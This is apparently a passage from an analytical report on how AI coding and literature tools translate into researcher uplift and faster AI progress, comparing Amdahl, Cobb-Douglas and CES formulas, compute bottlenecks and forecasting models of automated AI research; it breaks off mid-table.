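A forecaster who has separate speedups for literature work and coding still has to combine them into researcher uplift. A plain average doesn't work, because researchers spend more time on some tasks than on others, and AI may not help with the rest of their work at all. Economists and computer scientists have several formulas for this. The same speedups can give an uplift of 1.8 with one formula and 3.2 with another, mostly because the formulas rest on different assumptions about what researchers do with the time they save.

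### Amdahl's law

The most cautious of the common formulas takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl. In 1967 he argued that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains, because part of every program has to run one step at a time. For research, the formula is:

U = 1 / (sum of time share ÷ task speedup)

U is the researcher uplift. The sum covers all of a researcher's tasks, and those that AI doesn't help with have a speedup of 1.

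Suppose that, before AI, a researcher spent 6 hours of a 40-hour week on the literature (15 per cent), 16 on coding (40 per cent) and 18 on everything else (45 per cent). If AI makes literature work and coding five times as fast, they take 1.2 and 3.2 hours, and the old week's work fits into 22.4 hours. The uplift is 40 divided by 22.4, or 1.79.

| What AI speeds up | Hours for the old week's work | Researcher uplift |
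|---|---|---|
| Literature, 5x | 35.2 | 1.14 |
| Coding, 5x | 27.2 | 1.47 |
| Literature and coding, 5x | 22.4 | 1.79 |
| Literature and coding, infinitely fast | 18.0 | 2.22 |
| Literature and coding, 5x; everything else, 1.5x | 16.4 | 2.44 |

Faster literature work alone adds 14 per cent to a researcher's output. It adds 21 per cent if the researcher already codes five times as fast, because literature work then takes up a larger share of their time. A tool that seems unimportant today can therefore matter more once other tools have improved.

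The last two rows are the most useful for forecasting. Making everything else 1.5 times as fast helps more than making literature work and coding instantaneous. Once AI has sped up the tasks it is good at, most of the remaining gain has to come from the tasks it is bad at, such as choosing what to work on. The software engineer Fred Brooks made a similar argument about programming tools in the 1980s.

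Amdahl's law also gives a quick check on large claims. If AI leaves a quarter of the old work untouched, uplift can't exceed 4x, however fast everything else becomes. The 12x that Anthropic's staff reportedly claim would require the untouched work to take up no more than a twelfth of the old week, or about three hours and 20 minutes of a 40-hour week. That is hard to believe for anyone who attends meetings, unless AI has also changed the purpose of those meetings.

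The formula needs the share of time researchers spent on each task before they used AI. If the researcher in the example fills the freed hours with more of the same mix of work, coding falls from 40 to 14 per cent of the week and literature work from 15 to 5 per cent. A forecaster who surveyed researchers now and put these new shares into the formula would get an uplift of only 1.19. At a frontier company, the pre-AI shares now have to come from memory or old records.

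### What researchers do with the time they save

Amdahl's law gives the right answer if the researcher keeps producing the same mix of work, which in the example means 1.79 times as much of each kind. To do this, the researcher has to move most of the saved time into the work that AI doesn't speed up, which grows from 18 to 32 hours a week. Keeping the mix constant makes sense if every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, so that extra code is worthless without extra thinking.

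Most researchers probably have more freedom than that. They can run a second version of an experiment because the code is now cheap, or spend longer in the literature before choosing a method. The Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists have used since the 1920s to describe how labour and capital combine, allows for this. It multiplies the speedups together, each raised to the power of its time share:

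U = 5^0.15 × 5^0.40 × 1^0.45 = 2.42

Here the researcher does best by keeping the old timetable. The 16 hours of coding now produce five times as much code, the six hours of reading cover five times as many papers, and the other 18 hours produce as much as before. Output rises by less than a factor of five because each additional program or paper is worth less than the one before. METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests contained a square root because it used this formula with two equal shares.

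Both formulas are special cases of a more general one, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function. In the form that Kwa uses, extended to any number of tasks, it is:

U = (sum of time share × speedup^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

The Greek letter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one kind of work can stand in for another. Kwa compares strong complements, with a σ near zero, to left and right shoes, and close substitutes, with a high σ, to butter and margarine. Setting σ to 0 turns the formula into Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the result approaches Cobb-Douglas. For the example, the formula gives:

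| Elasticity (σ) | Researcher uplift | Time spent on literature and coding with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 1.79 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 35% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.42 | 55% |
| 2 | 3.20 | 86% |
| Infinite | 5.00 | 100% |

The last column shows how researchers would divide their time to produce as much value as possible. They move towards the work that AI can't do when the elasticity is low, and towards the work it can do when the elasticity is high. The 3.20 in the fourth row is also the ordinary average of the speedups, weighted by the old time shares. Forecasters can therefore safely use that average only if literature work and coding are good substitutes for everything else a researcher does, which few researchers would accept.

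With a fivefold speedup, the gap between 1.79 and 2.42 is tolerable given how uncertain the speedups are. It becomes much more important in a forecast of several years. Suppose that the speedup on literature work and coding doubles every year while the other 45 per cent of the work stays as it is:

| Speedup on both tasks | Uplift (Amdahl) | Growth | Uplift (Cobb-Douglas) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
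| 5x | 1.79 | | 2.42 | |
| 10x | 1.98 | 11% | 3.55 | 46% |
| 20x | 2.09 | 6% | 5.19 | 46% |
| 40x | 2.16 | 3% | 7.61 | 46% |

Under Amdahl's law, productivity growth from these tools has almost stopped after three years. Under Cobb-Douglas, it continues at 46 per cent a year for as long as the tools keep improving. Cobb-Douglas may be a reasonable approximation for speedups of five or ten times, but it also implies that infinitely fast tools would make the researcher infinitely productive. That can't be right, because no amount of code and paper summaries replaces the decision about what to test.

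We have little direct evidence about the elasticity. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues put most of their saved time back into research, and many reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. In Anthropic's trial with social scientists, the researchers who were offered Claude Code started more projects but didn't submit or post more papers. Both results are consistent with the faster tasks being poor substitutes for the slower ones. But the elasticity is probably higher over several years than over six months, because people need time to find new ways of working. For example, a researcher who used to spend a week deciding which of ten experiments to run may learn to run all ten.

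### Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code

In July 2026, Kwa found a way to estimate uplift at Anthropic without knowing the elasticity. The method starts from the eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge per day. Kwa interprets this figure as comparing the second quarter of 2026 with 2021 to 2024, and as an average across contributors, so it doesn't measure the change for the median contributor.

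Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, and assumes that coding took half of people's time before AI. The calculation includes no speedup for the other half. Under Cobb-Douglas, people keep spending half their time on code, so eight times as much code means they write it eight times as fast. The uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

One would expect this result to change a great deal with the elasticity, as it did in the worked example. It hardly changes at all:

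| Elasticity (σ) | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07 |

The eightfold figure measures how much code people produced, which depends on both how fast they coded and how long they spent coding. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people with fast coding tools will spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must have become extremely fast at it, which also frees many hours for the rest of their work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup per hour is enough to reach eight times the output. The uplift is roughly the same in both cases because the larger speedup applies to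 work with more limited value.

The algebra shows how closely these effects cancel. If M is the growth in code output and β (beta) the old time share of coding, then for values of σ near 1:

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The first term in the square brackets arises because a given speedup is worth more when code can replace other work. The second arises because, with a higher elasticity, a smaller speedup is enough to explain the observed output. The terms are equal when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of M = 8 happens to be close to this, so the bracket is only 0.08, and the uplift stays within 3 per cent of 2.83 for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2.

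This is partly luck, and it won't last if code output keeps rising. With a 30-fold increase in code, the same equations give an uplift of 3.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5 at an elasticity of 2. Kwa thought Anthropic's output might already have passed ten times the old level by the end of June, which would put the range of uplift at 2.9 to 3.4. So a forecaster can't put each new code count into the square-root formula and expect the same precision.

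Kwa also argues that code output is a better starting point than the coding speedup that trials try to measure. If we knew only that people coded eight times as fast, the uplift could be anything from 2.2 to 4.5 over the same range of elasticities. We would also have to know how they had changed their use of time, which the output figure already includes.

The eightfold increase also suggests that the elasticity is above zero. At σ = 0, people would never write more code than the rest of their work could use, so if coding used to take half their time, even infinitely fast coding would only double their output of code. Kwa thinks it reasonable to assume that Anthropic's staff write code less than 23 times as fast per hour as before and still spend more than 17 per cent of their time on it, which puts the elasticity at 0.5 or above. If so, Amdahl's law is too pessimistic for research at Anthropic.

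But the argument holds only if people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Someone who finds a high elasticity implausible can instead conclude from the eightfold increase that people are writing a lot of code they don't need. If Amdahl's law is right and half the work is still unaided, the uplift is below 2, no matter how much code Anthropic merges.

The result is also much more sensitive to the time share than to the elasticity. Kwa chose 50 per cent because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked, and acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it. Under Cobb-Douglas, a share of 30 per cent gives an uplift of 1.9, 40 per cent (as in the worked example) gives 2.3, and 60 per cent gives 3.5. Anthropic could narrow this range considerably by working out and publishing how its researchers spent their time in 2023.

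### Whether eight times the code is eight times the work

Kwa's second model drops the weak assumption that all code is equal. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script for plotting results, more than high-stakes code, such as a change to the software that runs a large training job. Kwa sets the speedup on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if writing low-stakes code becomes 27 times as fast, writing high-stakes code becomes three times as fast. He also treats the two kinds of code as poor substitutes for each other. The uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on whether low-stakes code took 90 or 30 per cent of coding time before AI.

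AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves a factor of about 4.4, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

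That correction comes from ten people using models from early 2025, and Kwa has a good argument that wordier code can't explain most of the increase at Anthropic. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. AI already wrote most of the code at the 2.5 stage, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than earlier ones. If so, the later rise, by a factor of about 3.2, would be mostly real. But Kwa concedes that people who code very fast may stop reading what the AI has written, which could let the code get longer unchecked.

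A company could measure this fairly easily by taking large samples of its human-written and AI-written code, having an AI remove every line the program doesn't need, and comparing how much of each sample is left.

Even concise code may not be worth much. Kwa gives examples of Cadillac tasks from METR. Staff built things they would never have built by hand, including a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a web interface for watching long agent runs, and someone redid a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. The CES formula already partly accounts for the low value of such tasks, because it treats each additional piece of code as worth less than the last, so a further discount may count the same problem twice.

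Kwa also suggests a minimum value for such code, on which people at METR mostly get a speedup of less than 25. Someone who spends an hour on a side project could have spent it writing important code by hand. If they chose sensibly, the side project is worth at least as much as the important code they could have written in that hour, and so at least a twenty-fifth as much as important code that would have taken equally long to write by hand.

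The choice may not be sensible, though. Writing code with an agent can be more fun than thinking about a difficult result, and a company that publishes how much code its staff write gives them a reason to write more. METR's first trial showed that developers can keep using a tool that slows them down. Kwa attributes part of that mistake to inexperience, which Anthropic's staff no longer have, but still finds it plausible that people spend too much time coding. This problem probably gets worse as the tools improve, whereas wordiness is closer to a fixed factor.

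Changes in who counts as a contributor seem less important. Anthropic divides the total by the number of people who have written code in the past twelve months. If salespeople have begun to make small changes with Claude's help, they lower the average, and the true increase per engineer is larger. If occasional contributors have stopped, the average rises without anyone working faster, though Kwa considers this unlikely. It would matter more if the increase were concentrated in jobs unrelated to research, because Anthropic also sells software, and product code can be valuable without improving the next model.

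Kwa estimates an overall uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The estimate would be higher if AI also helped with other work. Making the non-coding half 1.3 times as fast would raise the Cobb-Douglas figure from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic said in April that its overall pace of progress had risen by much less than a factor of two. That is consistent with these estimates because the pace also depends on computing power.

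Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush, who worked on its developer trials, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible for a single researcher but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one metric. He suggests that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the code might have very little value, which would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code. Under Cobb-Douglas, that gives an uplift of about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for Anthropic in the spring. Rush is also less sure than Kwa which people the eightfold figure describes.

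The disagreement is over how much the code count overstates useful code. Kwa thinks the factor is probably less than two, while Rush's example puts it at about three. If coding used to take half of people's time, any factor above two brings the uplift below 2. Rush's doubts seem justified, because the effects of wordy code and low-value code multiply, and nobody has published a measurement of either for current models. But even Rush's numbers imply a larger gain than most of the trials found, so the code count is still evidence that uplift has risen.

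### Anthropic's scenarios for whole fields

The same kind of calculation can cover whole fields of science, given data on how scientists spend their time. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, combines usage records with a survey of 528 researchers and an economic model. The records cover 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, all from individual subscriptions. About 129,000 were in the general Claude apps and 78,000 in Claude Code.

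The study relies on SciNet, a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields, which Althoff built with Cristian Alamos. SciNet includes an estimate of how many hours a year researchers spend on each task. Language models generated the list, and its creators checked it against thousands of papers and laboratory protocols. Another language model read each session and assigned it to a field and a task. 박정환's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, reports that in a test on 5,000 artificial sessions, this model chose the right field 83 per cent of the time and the right task 69 per cent of the time.

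Scientists don't use Claude in proportion to the time they spend on each kind of work:

| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |

The researchers also had a language model score how well AI could in theory do each task. Scientists used Claude two to four times as much for the highest-scoring fifth of tasks as those tasks' share of research time would suggest. They hardly used it for the lowest-scoring fifth, which contains most of the physical work.

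The economic model turns this into scenarios for research output. If current AI capabilities were fully used, AI would take over 27 to 52 per cent of the researcher hours that go into a new piece of research, with a median of 38 per cent, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). Output would rise to 2.02 times its old level in statistics and 1.96 times in computer science. If AI took over every step that isn't physical, output in these two fields would be 15 to 16 times as high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, notes that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. As 박정환 emphasises, Hermle and colleagues present these numbers as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts.

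The results are close to what Amdahl's law would give. If AI takes over a share of the hours and needs no human time, the uplift is 1 divided by the share that remains. Taking over 52 per cent gives 2.08, just above the figure for statistics. The median of 38 per cent gives 1.61, and the lowest value, 27 per cent, gives 1.37. The gain from current AI in a typical field would therefore be well short of the doubling reported in the headlines.

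Even those figures are too high if people have to write instructions and check results. If AI takes over half of a scientist's hours but every four hours of that work need one hour of human attention, the uplift is 1.6 instead of 2. The scientists Liao and colleagues studied followed up on AI output after about a third of their requests, so the correction may not be small.

A 16-fold gain would require people to do only about 6 per cent of the old work. If they actually had to do 12 per cent, the gain would be about eightfold, and if they had to do 3 per cent, it would be about 33-fold. Estimates of time use are rarely accurate to within a few percentage points, and these come from a language model. The scenario also assumes that AI can choose research questions and judge whether a result matters, since neither is physical work. Agents in the CRUX experiments lacked those abilities most.

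The share of time a task takes may also be a poor guide to how much it matters. In Anthropic's survey, scientists ranked generating ideas and gathering data as the most important activities for their results, but they used Claude relatively little for either. If an hour spent generating ideas contributes more to results than an hour of analysis, a model that weights tasks by hours will overstate the gain from speeding up analysis.

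Computer science is the field in the study closest to AI research, and AI researchers are already unusually heavy users. 박정환 reports that people in AI and machine learning make up 1.2 per cent of the world's researchers but account for 15.2 per cent of the Claude Code sessions. Most researchers also have duties that people at frontier companies don't. SciNet puts teaching, reviewing and other non-research work at 63.4 per cent of researchers' time, which the time shares in the table leave out. If AI doubled the speed of an academic's research but didn't speed up these other duties, their whole workload would go only 1.22 times as fast. At a company where nearly everyone's time goes into research, the same tools could come much closer to doubling a researcher's output.

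## From more productive researchers to faster progress

In the worked example with fivefold speedups, a researcher's output rose by a factor of 1.79 under Amdahl's law and 2.42 under Cobb-Douglas. The pace of progress rises by less than researchers' output because compute is limited and research has diminishing returns, unless better models speed up research enough to make up the difference.

### Computing power as a second input

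Greenblatt's rule of thumb treats algorithmic research, the search for ways to get more capability out of the same training compute, as the product of two inputs:

speed of algorithmic research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is the researcher uplift and compute is the computing power available for experiments, both measured as multiples of their starting levels. The exponents add to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 1.79 makes research 1.38 times as fast, and one of 2.42 makes it 1.63 times as fast.

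Greenblatt at Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which making researchers more productive doesn't affect. On that basis, overall progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.25 or 1.42.

The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible:

| Labour exponent | Research speed at uplift 1.79 | Research speed at uplift 2.42 | Uplift needed to double the overall pace |
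|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.38 | 1.63 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.50 | 1.86 | 3.7 |

Kwa's lower figure of about 3.5 for a doubling covers only algorithmic research. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling its overall pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If Anthropic meant the 4x from its staff survey, the required uplift would be about 40, more than a doubling would need even at the lowest exponent in the table.

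Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the start of April. He guessed that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because engineering is only some of the labour.

Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies effective research input by about 1.6 a year. This is as much as the entire effect of a 2.42-fold uplift. AI companies were already adding chips quickly before AI did much research, though, so this growth helps explain why progress has been fast but is not a reason to expect it to speed up.

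The labour in Greenblatt's rule is serial uplift (faster people), which speeds up research more than the same parallel uplift (more people). If the benefit of extra staff grew only with the square root of their number, four times as many researchers would be equivalent to a serial uplift of 2 and make research 1.46 times as fast, while a serial uplift of 4 would make it 2.14 times as fast. Running 20 coding agents is closer to having 20 assistants than to having a working day 20 times as long, although an agent that writes a program in ten minutes also shortens the wait for the next step.

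### Whether labour can replace compute

Greenblatt's rule is a Cobb-Douglas formula, so it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. The true elasticity matters little for today's uplift but a great deal for larger ones. The table shows the speed of research with compute fixed and labour given a weight of 0.55:

| Elasticity | Uplift of 2.42 | Uplift of 10 | Uplift of 100 |
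|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 3.55 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 4.79 | 35.4 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research can go at most 2.2 times as fast unless the company gets more chips, however capable the AI researchers become. A forecaster who predicts a very rapid acceleration from software alone must therefore believe that the elasticity is not far below 1.

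Better researchers can get more from the same compute by designing experiments more carefully, dropping bad ideas before testing them and learning more from small runs. But they eventually have to test ideas at the scale of a frontier model, which takes a lot of compute however carefully they plan. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates suggest.

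Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from companies' behaviour. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu tested this on 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

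Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for, because frontier models have grown and a realistic experiment needs more compute than it used to. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same companies' records therefore support either easy substitution or none, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of computing power or a certain number of large experiments.

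The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments a company can run, which is one of the quantities they wanted to study. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent.

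Some forecasters leave out labour. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill and two others, 2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, partly to keep the model simple. Under that assumption, making researchers more productive does not speed up progress.

Progress may also depend on the size of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the most important past improvements saved far more compute in large runs than in small ones. One was the switch to transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Frontier developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while developers of small models gained much less. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that such improvements change the exponent in the scaling law, the formula relating compute to performance,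 so their benefit keeps growing with the size of the run.

If most improvements are of this kind, a company with a fixed supply of chips would have trouble discovering and benefiting from them, even with an unlimited supply of AI researchers. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Researchers who expected their compute to stay fixed might have looked for different improvements, and AI researchers could do the same.

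### Ideas get harder to find

So far, the calculations give the immediate change in research speed. To see how long it lasts, economists use an idea production function, which in the form that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 is:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^φ

- A is algorithmic efficiency. If a company needs only a third as much compute to train an equally capable model, A has tripled.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.
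- R is research effort, with labour and compute combined.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps when many people work at once. At 1, twice the effort gives twice the discoveries, and below 1 some of the extra work overlaps.
- φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. At 1, every 1 per cent improvement is as hard to find as the last. Below 1, each takes more effort.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

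In most industries φ is well below 1. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing growth rates by the number of researchers behind them. In semiconductors, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the percentage improvement per researcher had fallen by a factor of about 18.

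AI seems to follow the same pattern, but much faster. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. If so, steady progress has required rapidly growing effort, and a single increase in effort can't permanently raise the growth rate.

Suppose that AI makes research 1.63 times as fast overnight and then never improves. Effort from other sources continues to triple every year, and for simplicity λ is 1 and φ is 0:

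| Years after the jump | Growth rate compared with no AI | Algorithmic efficiency compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 1.61 |

After three years, growth is almost back to its old rate. The company ends up about five months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, because its effort would have taken five months to grow 1.63-fold without AI. If φ is closer to 1, the extra growth fades more slowly, but the final lead is the same.

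### When better models speed up research again

The uplift in this example is fixed, but a real one will probably grow as models improve. Let f be the percentage by which research effort rises, through better AI, when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Progress then accelerates without any growth in staff or chips if:

f × λ/(1 − φ) > 1

The fraction λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research, the long-run percentage gain in efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort. If the return is 1, each 1 per cent gain in efficiency has to add more than 1 per cent to research effort for progress to speed up. If the return multiplied by the percentage that each 1 per cent gain adds to effort is below 1, and nothing else grows, each round of improvement is slower than the last.

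While staff and compute continue to grow, feedback that is too weak to sustain itself still multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − product). A product of 0.2 raises the growth rate by a quarter, 0.5 doubles it and 0.8 multiplies it by five. A forecaster can therefore reject an intelligence explosion and still expect AI to speed up progress permanently.

The elasticity between labour and compute becomes decisive once AI can replace human researchers entirely. More efficient algorithms would then let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu worked out when this would lead to explosive growth with a fixed amount of compute. If labour and compute are good substitutes, the return to research only has to exceed 1. With an elasticity of exactly 1 and Greenblatt's exponents, it has to exceed about 1.8. If the elasticity is below 1, φ has to be above 1, and then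 a constant number of people could have produced explosive growth without any AI.

Hardly anyone thinks φ is above 1, but a return to research above 1 is possible. Ege Erdil and colleagues' *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) applied several estimation methods to the American economy, computer chess and other software, and ran into serious measurement problems. Whitfill and Wu consider its evidence mixed.

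### The apple-picking model

The idea production function treats knowledge as one quantity, so it doesn't distinguish an easy discovery from a deep one. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, separate the two. They compare improvements to apples on a tree and AI agents to a cheap robot that can reach only the lower branches. People can reach every apple but pick more slowly. The share of apples left on the tree is:

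s × e^(−h − a) + (1 − s) × e^(−h)

Here s is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and h and a are how much people and AI search, adjusted for how quickly each finds apples. AI search appears only in the first term, so no amount of it reduces the number of apples at the top.

Suppose that AI can find 60 per cent of the possible improvements, and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. The company should spend only on AI until it has found about 93 per cent of the improvements within AI's reach. By then it has found 56 per cent of all improvements, whereas people would have found only 23 per cent for the same money. After that, the company should spend only on people, and each dollar finds the same fraction of the remaining improvements as it would have before AI.

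Cunningham and Shetty estimated in spring 2026 that agents could advance a well-studied optimisation problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work. Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already found most of what the agent can find. Progress therefore jumps with each new generation of models, then soon levels off.

Evidence from that period fits this description. Over two days, an agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small training program and found about 20 that worked, for an improvement of roughly 11 per cent. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two contributions from AI systems each saved about 1 per cent of training time, while Muon, an optimiser devised by people, saved 21 per cent. METR also compared the returns to spending on agents and on people in the speedrun. According to Cunningham and colleagues,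 the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

More recent models can find harder improvements, so these numbers are already dated. In the longer term, the number of improvements left at each level of difficulty matters more. If each generation of models uncovers enough new improvements to make the next generation's gain even larger, agents can keep accelerating progress by themselves. If most of the remaining improvements need deep ideas, agents will stall until people find some. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do better at work that is cheap and quick to test, such as finding better ways to prompt a model, than at pre-training, where it is expensive to learn whether a change works at scale.

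In reality the jumps would probably blur together, since companies release AI models often and human discoveries create new openings for agents. The model also leaves out how AI helps people with their own research, so it describes what agents do alone better than it describes researcher uplift.

### The AI Futures Model

Forecasting dates requires combining these parts and simulating them over time. The best-known attempt is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. It models one leading company and has four main steps.

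The model first estimates when a company will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for coding that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. The original version extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon such a system would need. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two methods, one based on company revenue and one on coding uplift, and gave the most weight to coding uplift.

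A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI currently makes coding at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. Growth from an uplift of 1.04, the low result in METR's second trial, would take about 45 months. A doubling time of ten months would delay the date by nearly as much, so the assumed trend matters about as much as the disputed level of uplift today.

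The next part of the model is research judgement, which its developers call taste. It covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, and better judgement helps it get more out of each one. The forecasters' central estimates imply that the best researcher at a company gets roughly four times as much from the same set of experiments as the median researcher.

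Compute limits what automated coding can achieve. Once AI can code any experiment almost immediately, the company mostly waits for chips, and further improvements in coding add little. Better judgement still helps because it raises the value of every experiment the chips can run.

The last step converts research effort into software efficiency through an idea production function with diminishing returns. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives the capability of the next model, which feeds back into coding and judgement. The 2026 update also includes the time the company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast acceleration less likely.

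The simulated outcomes range from superintelligence within months of full research automation to a feedback loop that fades until more chips arrive. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the original model gave a 26 per cent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 43 per cent chance within three years. In the update, Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60 per cent because the model seemed overconfident. These forecasts assume that companies move as fast as the technology allows.

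How fast AI research goes after coding is automated depends mainly on whether AI's judgement improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The evidence on this is thin, and the forecasters acknowledge that many of their parameters are intuitive guesses. They are somewhat encouraged that the time-horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the numbers for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

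METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Kwa, uses a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. If compute and algorithms continue to improve at current rates, the model's median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research and development is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. Kwa concludes that existing trends could produce extremely powerful AI even without full coding automation or superhuman judgement.

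### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

Cunningham and eight other economists ask whether AI already meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capability index, on which ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. One extra point is therefore equivalent to making algorithms roughly 15 per cent more efficient. With a return to research of 1, finding such an improvement at the same pace as before takes about 15 per cent more research effort. If a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by more than that, progress can accelerate without more staff or chips.

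For the feedback to sustain itself, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when trials hadn't shown any clear benefit from AI. If researchers became four times as productive between the two releases, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

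The 9 per cent is probably too high for the period as a whole. It is only right if the 4x is accurate and applies to total research effort, but compute didn't become four times as useful. Greenblatt's exponent would reduce the 9 per cent to about 5 per cent. The 4x also came from a survey about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

The AI Futures Project's numbers suggest that faster coding alone won't reach the threshold. If coding uplift doubles every five months and the index rises by 15 points a year, uplift grows by at most about 12 per cent per point, or about 6 per cent after allowing for compute. Better research judgement would have to make up the rest, which is consistent with the importance of judgement in the AI Futures Model.

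However, the 15 per cent threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. If research effort tripled every year in each case, the thresholds would be:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
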